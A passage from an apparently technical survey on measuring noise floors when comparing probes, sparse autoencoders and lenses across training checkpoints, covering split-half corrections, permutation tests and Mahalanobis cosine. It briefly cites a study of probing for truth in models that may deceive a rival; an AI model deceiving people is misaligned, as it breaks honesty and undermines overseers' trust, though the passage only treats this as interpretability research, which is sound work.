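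Omitting this step can hide a real change. In the running example, the full-size refit similarities are 0.90 and 0.80, so fits to half the data would have similarities of about 0.82 and 0.67, which give a ceiling of 0.74. The cosine of 0.75 between full-size fits is above that ceiling, so the change seems to disappear. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* describes the cosine between two half-samples of patients as the similarity to expect at the observed sample size, but that cosine is too low a reference for directions fitted to all the patients.

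The step is unnecessary when the comparison between checkpoints also uses halves. Alpman and Altun compare a half-size fit from one model with a half-size fit from the other, so the numerator and denominator contain the same noise, and applying the Spearman–Brown formula would be a mistake. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* also uses halves throughout. It combines all four pairings of a half from one side with a half from the other, which makes better use of the data than picking one.

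The halves have to be independent. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) fits a sentiment direction to 100 sentence pairs, four on each of 25 topics, and keeps each topic within one half. If a topic appeared in both halves, the two directions would share some noise and look more repeatable than they are. The study averages over 100 random splits so that the result doesn't depend on a single split. Because the splits reuse the same 100 pairs, they are not 100 independent measurements.

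The formula also assumes that doubling the data halves the noise. This is true for an average and roughly true for many probes, as the next section discusses, but repeated dictionary fits may find different features however much text they use. One way to check the assumption is to fit quarters of the sample as well. If the formula can't predict the similarity between fits to halves from the similarity between fits to quarters, there is little reason to trust its prediction for the full sample.

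### The smallest reliable difference between two single runs

Suppose each checkpoint has only one run, which yields a score such as a probe's accuracy or a dictionary's benchmark result. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of that score over reruns. The variances of two independent runs add, so the difference between their scores has a variance of $2\sigma^2$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. If $\sigma$ were known, the difference would have to exceed $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or $2.77\sigma$, to be significant at the 5% level.

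In practice the researcher has only an estimate $s$ from a few reruns, which may be too low. The $t$ distribution allows for this with a larger multiplier:

$$|\Delta|^* = t \cdot s\sqrt{2}.$$

With five reruns, $t$ is 2.78 and the smallest reliable difference is $3.93s$.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) applied this to SAEBench, the standard suite of tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Chanin ran each test five times with different seeds on one published SAE for Gemma-2-2b. Because the SAE stayed the same, all the variation came from the tests.

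One of the least noisy tests was sae-probes, which trains simple classifiers on a handful of SAE features over 113 datasets. With five features per classifier, its accuracy averaged 0.800 with a standard deviation of 0.002. The smallest reliable difference was 0.008, so a rise from 0.80 to 0.81 would count as a difference. Targeted probe perturbation, which removes the features most important to one concept and checks whether classifiers for other concepts still work, was much noisier. With 50 features removed, its score averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. The smallest reliable difference was 0.083, so even a rise from 0.09 to 0.17 would be too small to count.

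These thresholds apply to two single runs on dictionaries much like this one. A test's standard deviation can vary widely between dictionaries. For targeted probe perturbation with 50 features removed, it ranged from 0.003 to 0.025 across the four SAEs Chanin examined, so measuring it on your own dictionaries is safer. Averaging $S$ runs of each dictionary lowers the threshold to $t \cdot s\sqrt{2/S}$. Chanin gives this as roughly $1.6s$ for three runs and $1.0s$ for five, but the formula gives $2.27s$ and $1.46s$ with the $t$ values Chanin specifies.

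The thresholds also leave out the noise from training the dictionary. If each checkpoint has its own SAE, part of the difference in scores comes from random variation between the two training runs. To measure this, Chanin trained four similar SAE designs with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures showed differences between the designs that were clearly larger than chance, and four of those were basic measures of reconstruction. On several others, including some settings of targeted probe perturbation, a different design scored best with each seed. A comparison of two checkpoints therefore needs the standard deviation over retrained dictionaries, which can be much larger than the standard deviation over reruns of the test.

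A test can have a low threshold and still measure the wrong thing. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's output directions so that they no longer matched its features, the sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, because it depends only on when features are active. The score would therefore be the same for two checkpoints' dictionaries that differed only in their output directions. The chance level is also high, since an SAE with random weights scored 0.745.

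### How many refits are enough

The table shows how the number of refits limits what the researcher can conclude. $s$ is the standard deviation estimated from the refits, and the middle columns assume that the scores are normally distributed.

| Refits | Smallest reliable difference between two single runs | 95% interval for the true standard deviation | Smallest p-value with this many refits at each checkpoint |
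|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $18.0s$ | $0.4s$ to $32s$ | 0.33 |
| 3 | $6.1s$ | $0.5s$ to $6.3s$ | 0.10 |
| 5 | $3.9s$ | $0.6s$ to $2.9s$ | 0.008 |
| 10 | $3.2s$ | $0.7s$ to $1.8s$ | 0.00001 |
| 20 | $3.0s$ | $0.8s$ to $1.5s$ | below 0.00001 |

Two refits can show that there is noise, but they give a very poor estimate of its size. Five refits are a reasonable minimum, and ten are noticeably better. Beyond ten, it is usually better to use the compute for more data per fit. More refits are still useful if an artifact occasionally fails outright, because a small set can miss the failures. Two of the ten PolyPythias runs at the largest model size were outliers, and a random five of those ten would include neither of them 22% of the time.

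The table lists the number of fits rather than the number of pairs because pairs that share a fit are not independent. $K$ fits form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, and each fit is in $K-1$ of them. With five fits, one bad fit lowers four of the ten similarities. Suppose each fit raises or lowers the similarity of every pair it belongs to by an independent amount with variance $\tau^2$. One pair's similarity then has a variance of $2\tau^2$, and the average over all pairs has a variance of $4\tau^2/K$. Treating the pairs as independent would give $4\tau^2/(K(K-1))$, which makes the standard error too small by a factor of $\sqrt{K-1}$. That factor is 2 for five fits and 3 for ten.

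To get a reliable interval, the researcher resamples whole fits. Each bootstrap round draws $K$ fits with replacement from each checkpoint, then recalculates both refit similarities, the similarity between checkpoints and the excess change. The interval is the middle 95% of the results from a few thousand rounds. Each round must skip pairs that match a fit with its own copy, because their similarity is 1 and would inflate the refit similarity. If the two checkpoints share samples, each round draws the matching fits together.

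Alpman and Altun had the same problem with models instead of fits. Their six models form 30 ordered pairs, so they resampled the source models and the target models as well as the pairs. They caution that intervals from so few models may be too narrow, and the same caution applies to a bootstrap over five fits.

### The smallest possible p-value

The test in the previous section compares the distance between checkpoints with $B$ distances between refits. Its p-value can't be lower than $1/(B+1)$, so getting below 0.05 takes at least 20 distances. These must come from pairs that share no refits, so the test needs at least 40 refits. Five refits give ten pairs, but those pairs overlap, so they can't be used instead.

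Shuffling the checkpoint labels needs far fewer fits. The researcher calculates how much more the fits differ between checkpoints than within them, then shuffles the labels among the fits and repeats the calculation. If the checkpoint makes no difference, the result from the real labels should not be unusual among the shuffled results. With five fits at each checkpoint, there are 252 ways to assign the labels. Swapping the two checkpoints' names leaves the result unchanged, so only 126 are distinct and the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008.

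Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the real labelling has to be among those counted. If $b$ of $m$ random relabellings do at least as well as the real one, many programs report $b/m$, which can be zero. The previous section's formula, here $(b+1)/(m+1)$, counts the real labelling and so can't be zero. The difference matters most with many tests. In their example, 1,000 relabellings for each of 30,000 genes would produce about 30 p-values of zero even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them. With only 126 distinct labellings, it is simplest to go through them all. Drawing thousands at random doesn't help, because the real labelling keeps coming up.

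A researcher who tests 32 layers and divides the 5% level among them needs a p-value below 0.0016, which requires at least seven fits per checkpoint. A shared-sample comparison also needs more fits, because labels can only be swapped within each matched pair. Five pairs give 16 distinct labellings and a smallest possible p-value of 0.06, so the usual 5% level requires at least six pairs.

A small p-value means that the two groups of fits differ in some way. They may have the same true direction but different amounts of noise, which is another reason to report both refit similarities.

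### When to subtract, divide or test

The label test is suited to checking whether anything changed. It requires no model of the noise, so it works for dictionaries and overlap scores as well as for cosines. But it doesn't measure the size of the change, and with enough fits even a trivial change becomes statistically significant.

Subtraction gives the size in the score's own units. In the running example, the excess change is 0.85 − 0.75, or 0.10. For squared distances between fitted vectors, subtraction removes the noise exactly on average. If the noise adds $n_1$ and $n_2$ to the squared lengths at the two checkpoints, then

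$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f_1 - f_2\|^2 = \|s_1 - s_2\|^2 + n_1 + n_2,$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are fits from the two checkpoints. Refits at the first checkpoint differ by $2n_1$ on average and refits at the second by $2n_2$, so subtracting the mean of those two values leaves only the real change.

For cosines, the excess found by subtraction is $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}\,(1 - c_{\text{true}})$ under the noise model, so it shrinks as the artifact gets noisier. The same true change that gives 0.10 in the running example would give only 0.06 if both refit similarities were 0.50. A researcher who subtracts could conclude that a noisy probe's direction moved less than a stable one's, when both moved equally. Dividing avoids this, so it is better for comparing the size of changes between artifacts with different amounts of noise.

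Division relies on the noise model, though, which was made for cosines and correlations. No similar derivation exists for, say, the match rate between two dictionaries. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, lists further cautions from the psychologist Paul Muchinsky: corrected correlations are not directly comparable with uncorrected ones, are unsuitable for significance tests, and do not replace precise measurement. It makes sense to run significance tests on the raw scores and use the corrected value only as an estimate of size.

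Wilam both subtracts and divides. To measure how fast the neurons for a Python construct change, Wilam subtracts the 16% turnover between twin sets of prompts. To decide whether they have settled, Wilam divides the overlap between checkpoints by the overlap between twins. The intervals come from resampling the 169 constructs, so they show how much the typical result depends on which constructs are in the study. (Wilam also added artificial settling points to the data to check that the method would detect them.)

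Wilam refines subtraction by estimating the largest possible excess, which is limited because even unrelated sets of neurons overlap somewhat. It estimates this maximum as the overlap between twins minus the overlap between different constructs, or 0.73 to 0.80. Early in training, the excess over 50,000 to 100,000 steps reached 97% of the maximum. Almost the whole set had changed by then, so a longer gap between checkpoints could hardly have increased the excess.

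## Probes and concept directions

Refits of a probe often have similar accuracy but very different directions, so the noise floor for accuracy is a poor guide to the floor for direction. Applying a probe from one checkpoint to another is a third comparison and has its own noise floor.

### Why many directions classify equally well

A logistic-regression probe gives each activation vector $x$ the score $w \cdot x + b$. The fit chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

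$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot x_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \|w\|^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The first term penalises wrong predictions, and the second (regularisation) keeps the weights small. Difference-in-means skips the optimisation and uses $w = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, the gap between the two class averages.

Alpman and Altun connect the two methods with a single formula:

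$$w(\gamma) = \left[(1-\gamma)\,\Sigma_W + \gamma\,\bar{\sigma}^2 I\right]^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the activations within a class and $\bar{\sigma}^2$ is their average variance. At $\gamma = 1$, the result is the difference in means. Near $\gamma = 0$, the formula divides each component of the mean difference by the variance along it, which is roughly what weakly regularised logistic regression does.

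The noise comes from that division. If activations have variance $\lambda_k$ along some direction, the sampling error in the mean difference along it is proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$ before the division and $1/\sqrt{\lambda_k}$ after it. If one direction has a ten-thousandth of another's variance, the error in its weight is therefore 100 times larger. The two errors affect the probe's scores equally, because the standard deviation of activations is 100 times smaller along the low-variance direction, but the larger error dominates in a cosine. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports fewer than 100 effective dimensions for its data in an 8,192-dimensional space, so these errors can accumulate across thousands of low-variance directions.

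Alpman and Altun's results show that probes can classify well even when their directions depend heavily on which data they were fitted to. On a set of harmful and harmless requests, two probes with $\gamma = 0.3$, fitted to separate halves of the data, had a cosine of only 0.09. Such probes had an AUC of 0.967 at $\gamma = 0.1$ and 0.974 at $\gamma = 0.5$. Difference-in-means had only a slightly higher AUC, 0.980, but its directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.97.

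*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports an average cosine of 0.25 between ten probes trained on different sets of 500 samples from one distribution. The low cosine doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the probes learned substantially different decision boundaries, since they might still give nearly the same scores. If the ten probes had come from ten checkpoints, a researcher could easily have mistaken this variation for evidence that training kept changing how the model represents toxicity.

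### Accuracy at each checkpoint

The floor for accuracy can be very low. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained small transformers on moves from the board game Othello and on an artificial world of moving discs, then fitted probes to read the state of the board or the discs from the activations. Their score is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's error to the error of a guess that ignores the model. Refitting a linear probe six to ten times on the same model, with new starting weights and a new held-out split, moved this score by at most 0.0007. Retraining the models with three seeds gave standard deviations in the score of up to 0.004. A floor from refits alone would have been far too low to support a claim about the training recipe.

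Each of those probes had about 1.2 million examples. Many language-model probes have a few hundred, so their refit noise should be larger. The balance between refit noise and variation between retrained models also depends on what the probe is for. Brodjian and colleagues used the same probes to edit the model's internal board and measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, whether its next-move predictions changed to match. On standard Othello, refits moved this result by up to 0.016, close to the standard deviation of 0.015 between retrained models. Under one simplified set of rules, that standard deviation was 0.245, mostly because they chose the best edit settings again for each model. With the settings fixed, it was 0.05 to 0.07.

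Earlier work on probes addressed a different problem, which is that a probe might learn a task by itself instead of finding information in the model. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks, which give the inputs arbitrary labels and measure how well the same kind of probe learns them. Shuffling the real labels is a simpler check. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, trained probes to recognise which of 30 personas a chat model had adopted. The AUC was 0.73 to 0.97 with the real labels and 0.500 with shuffled ones, so the activations contained information about the persona.

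A chance-level null such as the 0.500 does not help in judging a change from 0.97 to 0.96 between two checkpoints. The standard deviation across cross-validation folds (0.001 to 0.005) is more useful, but it is only a rough guide because the folds reuse the same conversations.

### Cosines between directions

Estimating a noise floor for a cosine requires new data, not just new seeds. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) used a reward model's activations to fit a direction that predicts which of two responses people prefer. Directions fitted with ten different seeds on the same data had a cosine of 0.9999 with each other, while those fitted on five different train-test splits had a cosine of 0.865. Even 0.865 is probably higher than the cosine would be on entirely separate data. If each split trained on a random 60% of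 the data, as in the paper's main experiments, any two splits would share about 60% of their training data. The simple noise model would then put the cosine on entirely separate data at roughly 0.66.

Some common stability checks are much easier to pass than they look, because the two directions they compare are fitted to overlapping data. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) fits probes with 2,049 parameters to 64 examples, and warns that a probe's accuracy may be robust even when its direction is noisy. It resamples the training pairs 200 times, refits the probe each time, and calls a direction stable if the refits have an average cosine above 0.8 with the direction from the full data.

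For a difference in means, we can work out what that threshold implies. The full-data direction is $s + e$, and each bootstrap direction is $s + e + e'$, where $e'$ is new noise of about the same size as $e$. The expected cosine is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+v}{1+2v}},$$

which is 0.8 when $v$ is 1.29. Two fits to separate samples would then have a cosine of only 0.44. Even with no signal at all, the bootstrap cosine would be about 0.71. The exact numbers would differ for a logistic-regression probe, but the shared error $e$ inflates the cosine in the same way.

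*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares mean-difference vectors from small samples with a reference vector from 500 pairs. For most of its 36 datasets, 100 pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.9. If the 100 pairs are among the 500, a cosine of 0.9 with the reference corresponds to about 0.76 between vectors from two separate samples of 100. A researcher who fits each checkpoint's direction on a different set of 100 pairs should therefore expect a cosine of about 0.76 even if the model has not changed.

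A concept direction also depends on which model wrote the examples used to compute it. Eldagla and colleagues gave two language models identical prompts and had each write contrasting examples of six concepts, such as confidence and formatting. Directions from two halves of one model's examples had cosines of 0.85 to 0.99, but the average between directions from different models' examples was only 0.67, and for repetition the cosine was −0.25. If each checkpoint writes its own examples, a change in writing style can therefore look like a change in how the model represents the concept, and comparing two halves of one checkpoint's examples won't reveal this.

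### How scaling changes a cosine

A cosine also depends on the units of each coordinate. Suppose the mean differences at two checkpoints are (50, 1, 0) and (50, 0, 1). Their cosine is 0.9996, because the first coordinate dominates. If activations have a standard deviation of 100 in that coordinate and 1 in the others, dividing by the standard deviations gives (0.5, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 1), and the cosine falls to 0.2. This matters in practice because residual streams contain a few coordinates with very large values.

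Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured the effect on four base models and the reasoning models that DeepSeek made from them by distillation (fine-tuning on a stronger model's outputs). Tsatsos computed the direction as the difference in means between unsafe and safe XSTest prompts, using eight overlapping training folds that each left out one group of prompts. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the raw cosine between the base and distilled directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across folds. Dividing both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations gave an average cosine of 0.820, with a 95% interval of ±0.007. The layer varied between folds, which may explain some of the raw spread, but the scaled cosines came from the same folds and layers.

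Tsatsos also tried dividing each model's activations by its own standard deviations, which changed the cosines by at most 0.013. Using one shared set of standard deviations is still safer for comparing checkpoints, because separate sets mix changes in scale with changes in direction. Probe weights scale inversely to activations, so if a researcher divides a coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting, the fitted weight must be divided by that same standard deviation to get the weight on the original coordinate. Weights from two standardised probes are comparable only after this conversion, or if both probes used the same standard deviations.

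In the shared units, distillation rotated the safety direction by 30 to 35 degrees. A split-half correction for noise changed the cosines by at most 0.03, so noise explains little of the rotation. Tsatsos had no noise floor for logistic-regression probes. The cosines between the base model's probe and the distilled model's probe were 0.67 to 0.77. Tsatsos treats these as lower bounds on the probes' agreement because two probes trained on the same model would also differ.

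Tsatsos then compared the safety direction with 38 control directions based on unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". The controls rotated about as much as the safety direction. This rules out a claim that distillation targeted the safety direction in particular, but the controls don't provide a noise floor for whether that direction moved, since distillation changed them too.

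### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

Dividing by standard deviations treats each coordinate separately and so ignores the correlations between them. Mahalanobis cosine similarity includes the correlations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(u, v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma\, u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma\, v}},$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the weights of two probes and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations over a chosen set of texts. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those texts. Two probes with perpendicular weights but identical scores have an ordinary cosine of 0 and a Mahalanobis cosine of 1.

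*Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) used this measure on five refits of a detector for AI-generated images. The decision boundary was reproducible, but the individual directions in an eight-direction version of the detector were not.

The Mahalanobis cosine also predicts how well a probe generalises. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested truthfulness probes on kinds of data they had not been trained on, and compared each with a reference probe trained on the new kind of data. The Mahalanobis cosine between the two probes explained 98% of the variance in the first probe's AUC on the new data, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) extended the test to other models, layers and topics. The Mahalanobis cosine explained over 93% of the variance in every case, and the ordinary cosine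 explained between 6% and 72%.

Their explanation uses the separation $s$, the distance between the two classes' average scores divided by the spread within a class. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUC is $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A good reference probe separates the classes so well that its scores nearly match the labels, so its Mahalanobis cosine with the first probe is approximately the correlation between the first probe's scores and the labels. With equal class sizes, that correlation is $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$. An $s$ of 1 gives an AUC of 0.76 and a cosine of 0.45, and an $s$ of 2 gives 0.92 and 0.71. The AUC and the cosine both level off as $s$ grows, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line.

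The relationship is weaker for difference-in-means probes, where the share of variance explained fell to 79%, and when the classes are unbalanced. It also requires the full covariance matrix. In the main truthfulness test, using only the variance of each coordinate lowered the share of variance explained from 98% to 44%, so the simple scaling in the previous section cannot replace the full matrix.

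Ying and colleagues compared probes for different tasks within one model, but comparing checkpoints also requires choosing which checkpoint's covariance to use as $\Sigma$. It makes sense to estimate $\Sigma$ from one checkpoint on held-out text and use it for both the refits and the comparison between checkpoints. A high value means that the two probes rank texts similarly, but their directions could still have different effects when added to the activations to steer the model, because low-variance components can matter there.

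### Carrying a probe to another checkpoint

A probe can remain useful even after the concept direction rotates substantially. When Tsatsos applied each base model's logistic-regression probe unchanged to its distilled successor, the AUC on XSTest changed by −0.011 to +0.010 from starting values of 0.88 to 0.93. On separate OR-Bench prompts, it changed by −0.015 to +0.042. The XSTest intervals allow for small losses, up to 0.045 in one family, and Tsatsos notes that they are too narrow because the folds overlap.

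If the two classes were round Gaussian clouds, a probe at an angle $\theta$ to the best direction would keep a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation between them. For these rotations that is 82% to 86%, but the old probes kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that the probes hardly used. (The evidence for this is four model families, with p = 0.035.)

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay stable even when all of them shift. At their default threshold, the base probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are harmless. The same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the distilled models. Researchers who want a working monitor should therefore also report accuracy at the original threshold.

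*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compares the base model's probe with probes refitted at each checkpoint while an Olmo 3 model went through reinforcement learning on code. Each prompt assigned tasks to several names, and the probes were used to identify the task assigned to one of them. The base model's probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714 in accuracy, while the refitted probes fell only to 0.792.

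Refitting thus recovers about half of the accuracy the old probe lost. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against attributing this half to rotation and the other half to lost information. The new probes may not recover everything the model still represents, and the study doesn't report how much their accuracy varies across repeated fits at one checkpoint. Still, fitting noise alone is unlikely to explain either decline, because both are steady across checkpoints.

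Refitting can also create a difference that isn't in the model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies probes for the truth in models that may deceive a rival but not an ally. In one variant, an old probe and a refitted one both classified the ally trials perfectly. On the rival trials, the old probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080. Both were tested on the same model and data, so the whole gap came from the probes. Two refits can therefore be perfectly accurate on the fitting distribution and still disagree elsewhere, so the noise floor has to be measured on the same test data as the claim.

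How well a probe works on later checkpoints also depends on its type. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes on early pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 to forecast benchmark performance at later ones. One design, trained at step 200,000, still had an AUC of about 0.75 at the final checkpoint. The AUC of another, which used LoRA (a small set of added weights), fell from 0.67 to 0.56 when the probe was moved to later checkpoints. The second design's decline alone would have been a misleading measure of how much the model had changed.

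### Separating noise from real mismatch

Alpman and Altun separate the reasons that a transferred direction can disagree with a native one, meaning a direction fit directly on the target model. They worked with different language models instead of checkpoints of one model, so they had to align the activation spaces first. They ran 600 neutral sentences, called anchors, through both models and found the rotation that best matched the two sets of activations. They split each probe's training data into disjoint halves, compared the first model's rotated probe from one half with the second model's probe from the other half, did the same with the halves swapped, and averaged the two cosines. Using opposite halves keeps the two models' probes from sharing sampling errors. Finally, they applied the correction for attenuation from the previous section.

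After centring, 600 anchors span at most 599 dimensions, and the rotation discards any part of a probe outside that span. This loss limits the agreement that can be measured, even without noise or any disagreement between the models. Alpman and Altun estimated that limit and divided the corrected cosine by it. The result measures how well the models' directions match, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

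The table gives their results for difference-in-means probes on 12 ordered pairs of models. The last column shows how far the AUC exceeds 0.5 after transfer, as a share of the native probe's excess over 0.5.

| Task | Cosine between halves in one model | Loss from the anchor span | Agreement after both corrections | Above-chance AUC kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (hh-rlhf) | 0.97 | 10.5% | 0.63 | 99.5% |
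| Unsafe prompts (XSTest) | 0.97 | 15.9% | 0.51 | 98.8% |
| True statements (TruthfulQA) | 0.95 | 18.3% | 0.37 | 85.6% |
| Hard maths problems (MATH-500) | 0.78 | 30.4% | 0.21 | 94.6% |

For XSTest, multiplying the three parts gives a raw cosine of about 0.41. Removing the noise raises it only to 0.43, and also removing the span loss raises it to 0.51, so most of the disagreement is real. With $\gamma = 0.3$, the cosine between halves was 0.16, which would put the raw cosine between models below 0.08. After both corrections, the cosine between models was 0.47, close to the result for difference-in-means. Without the corrections, the two types of probe would have given very different results for the same models, even though nearly all of the gap between them was noise.

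TruthfulQA is an exception. Its corrected agreement was 0.23 at $\gamma = 0.3$ and 0.37 for difference-in-means, so the directions with little variance matched less well even after the correction. The MATH-500 figures are the least certain because each half had only 54 examples.

Two checkpoints from one training run normally share a coordinate system, so comparing them needs no rotation and involves no span loss. If a researcher aligns them anyway, the alignment is also fitted, so it should be repeated with every refit.

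Alpman and Altun also found that choosing the regularisation strength by cross-validation can change the probe as the training set grows. On XSTest, larger training sets led to weaker regularisation and lowered the logistic probe's AUC from 0.98 to 0.96. This could also happen between checkpoints if cross-validation gives a different strength for each. Fixing the strength avoids the problem; otherwise, every refit has to repeat the cross-validation.

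### A procedure for comparing probes

1. **Fix the recipe.** Use the same layer, token position, type of probe, regularisation and source of text at both checkpoints. Take the scaling from one checkpoint and apply it to both.

2. **Set aside test prompts and split the rest.** Keep prompts on one topic, or built from one template, in the same half. Repeat the split many times, or draw at least five separate samples if there is enough data.

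3. **Measure accuracy.** Refit the probe at each checkpoint and score every fit on the same test prompts. Compare the change with the variation between refits, and resample the test prompts to see whether the change depends on them.

4. **Measure direction.** Compare fits from different halves, both within each checkpoint and between checkpoints. Report the scaled cosine with its correction for attenuation, and the Mahalanobis cosine on held-out text. If refits at one checkpoint have a cosine near zero, use more data, stronger regularisation or difference-in-means before making any claim about rotation.

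5. **Measure transfer.** Apply several of the earlier checkpoint's probes to the later one, and compare them with new probes fitted there on the same amount of data. Report both the AUC and the accuracy at the original threshold. For the floor, compare probes from separate samples at one checkpoint on the same test prompts.

6. **Read the three results together.** If only the corrected cosine falls, the direction moved but the old probe still works. If transfer falls and refitted accuracy doesn't, the information is still there but the old probe no longer reads it well. If refitted accuracy also falls by more than its floor, the property has become harder for this kind of probe to read, though the model may still represent it in another form.

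## Lenses

Unlike a probe, which tests for one property the researcher chose in advance, a lens gives a ranked list of words, so it can reveal content nobody was looking for. Researchers compare checkpoints using these lists or the matrices behind them, and the amount of noise depends on the kind of lens.

### Three lenses and where their noise comes from

The logit lens involves no fitting. It takes the activation vector $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, applies the model's final normalisation and multiplies by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which normally turns the last layer's activations into a score for every token:

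$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)).$$

Running the lens twice on the same checkpoint and text gives identical results, so there is no refit noise, and the only noise comes from the choice of test text. However, the lens relies on the assumption that every layer represents a word in the same direction as the last layer does. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) notes that this makes the lens unreliable in early layers and useless on some models. A change in the lens's readouts between checkpoints may therefore mean only that a layer has become better or worse aligned with the output.

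Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 to correct for this. It uses a matrix and a bias vector for each layer, trained so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. The result depends on the training text and on when training stops. The public collection *Tuned Lenses* has three lenses for the base Olmo 3 7B model, each trained on a different corpus.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix is close to the identity, and nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens comes from the bias. If the same is true at two checkpoints, their early-layer matrices will agree closely regardless of what training changed between them.

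Gurnee and colleagues proposed the Jacobian lens instead. It measures how a small change to an activation at position $t$ affects the final layer at that position and every later one. This effect is a matrix of partial derivatives, called a Jacobian. It differs from one context to another, so the lens uses the average:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_{\,u \ge t}\;\frac{\partial h_{L,u}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

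Here $L$ is the last layer, $u$ is position $t$ or any later one, and the mean covers every $t$ in every prompt.

The readout is $\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$, which reduces to the logit lens when $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix $I$.

To estimate $J_\ell$, the code runs one forward pass per prompt, then one backward pass for each coordinate of the final activation, which means 4,096 backward passes per prompt for Olmo 3 7B. Each backward pass gives one row of the Jacobian at every layer. The code averages the rows over positions within each prompt and then over prompts. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens.

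This procedure has no random seed, so two fits on the same prompts are identical and all the noise comes from the choice of prompts. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineering analysis of GPT-2 medium, compared lenses fitted on separate sets of prompts and found that the error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ prompts. The noise $v$ of the earlier sections is a squared error, so it falls as $1/n$. The error at layer 4 was about four times the error at layer 20, so a noise floor measured at one layer does not apply to another.

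The noise also differs between directions. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that averaging favours directions whose effect is consistent across contexts. If a direction's effect varies a lot, its average may be small and the scatter around it large, which makes $v$ large. The floor is therefore best measured on the words or directions the claim is about. Gurnee and colleagues add that the individual Jacobians are sometimes heavy-tailed, so a single unusual prompt can shift the average noticeably.

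Some implementations save compute with approximations that add noise. The lenses in *jspace-lenses* replace the 4,096 backward passes with 32 random projections per prompt. In the standard version of this method, a vector $z$ of random signs gives $z^\top J$ in one backward pass, and $z(z^\top J)$ equals $J$ on average. But the squared error of one estimate is about $d$ times the squared size of $J$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With new vectors for each of 1,000 prompts, $v$ is $4{,}096/(32 \times 1{,}000)$, or 0.13. Two refits would have a cosine of only about 0.89 even if every prompt had the same Jacobian.

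### How the identity part hides change

*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* covers 24 checkpoints from pretraining, midtraining and long-context extension. Computing a full matrix for each checkpoint would take 4,096 backward passes per prompt, so the series records $J^\top v$ at layer 20 for 32 random directions $v$, which takes 32 passes. The directions are the same at every checkpoint, so they add no noise to the comparison.

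Because of the residual stream's pass-through, the Jacobian is $J = I + M$, where $M$ is the contribution of the later layers, and

$$J^\top v = v + M^\top v.$$

Let $v$ have length 1, and let $a$ and $b$ be the values of $M^\top v$ at two checkpoints. The raw cosine compares $v + a$ with $v + b$. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ have the same length $m$ and are perpendicular to each other and to $v$, so that the later layers have nothing in common. The cosine is then

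$$\frac{(v+a)\cdot(v+b)}{\|v+a\|\,\|v+b\|} = \frac{1}{1+m^2}.$$

With $m = 0.98$, this is 0.51, close to the cosine of 0.509 between the randomly initialised and fully trained models. In reality the two contributions probably differ in length, but the cause is the same. Subtracting $v$ from both vectors leaves only $a$ and $b$, and the cosine falls to 0.008. After the subtraction, each checkpoint is also closer to the final model than the one before it.

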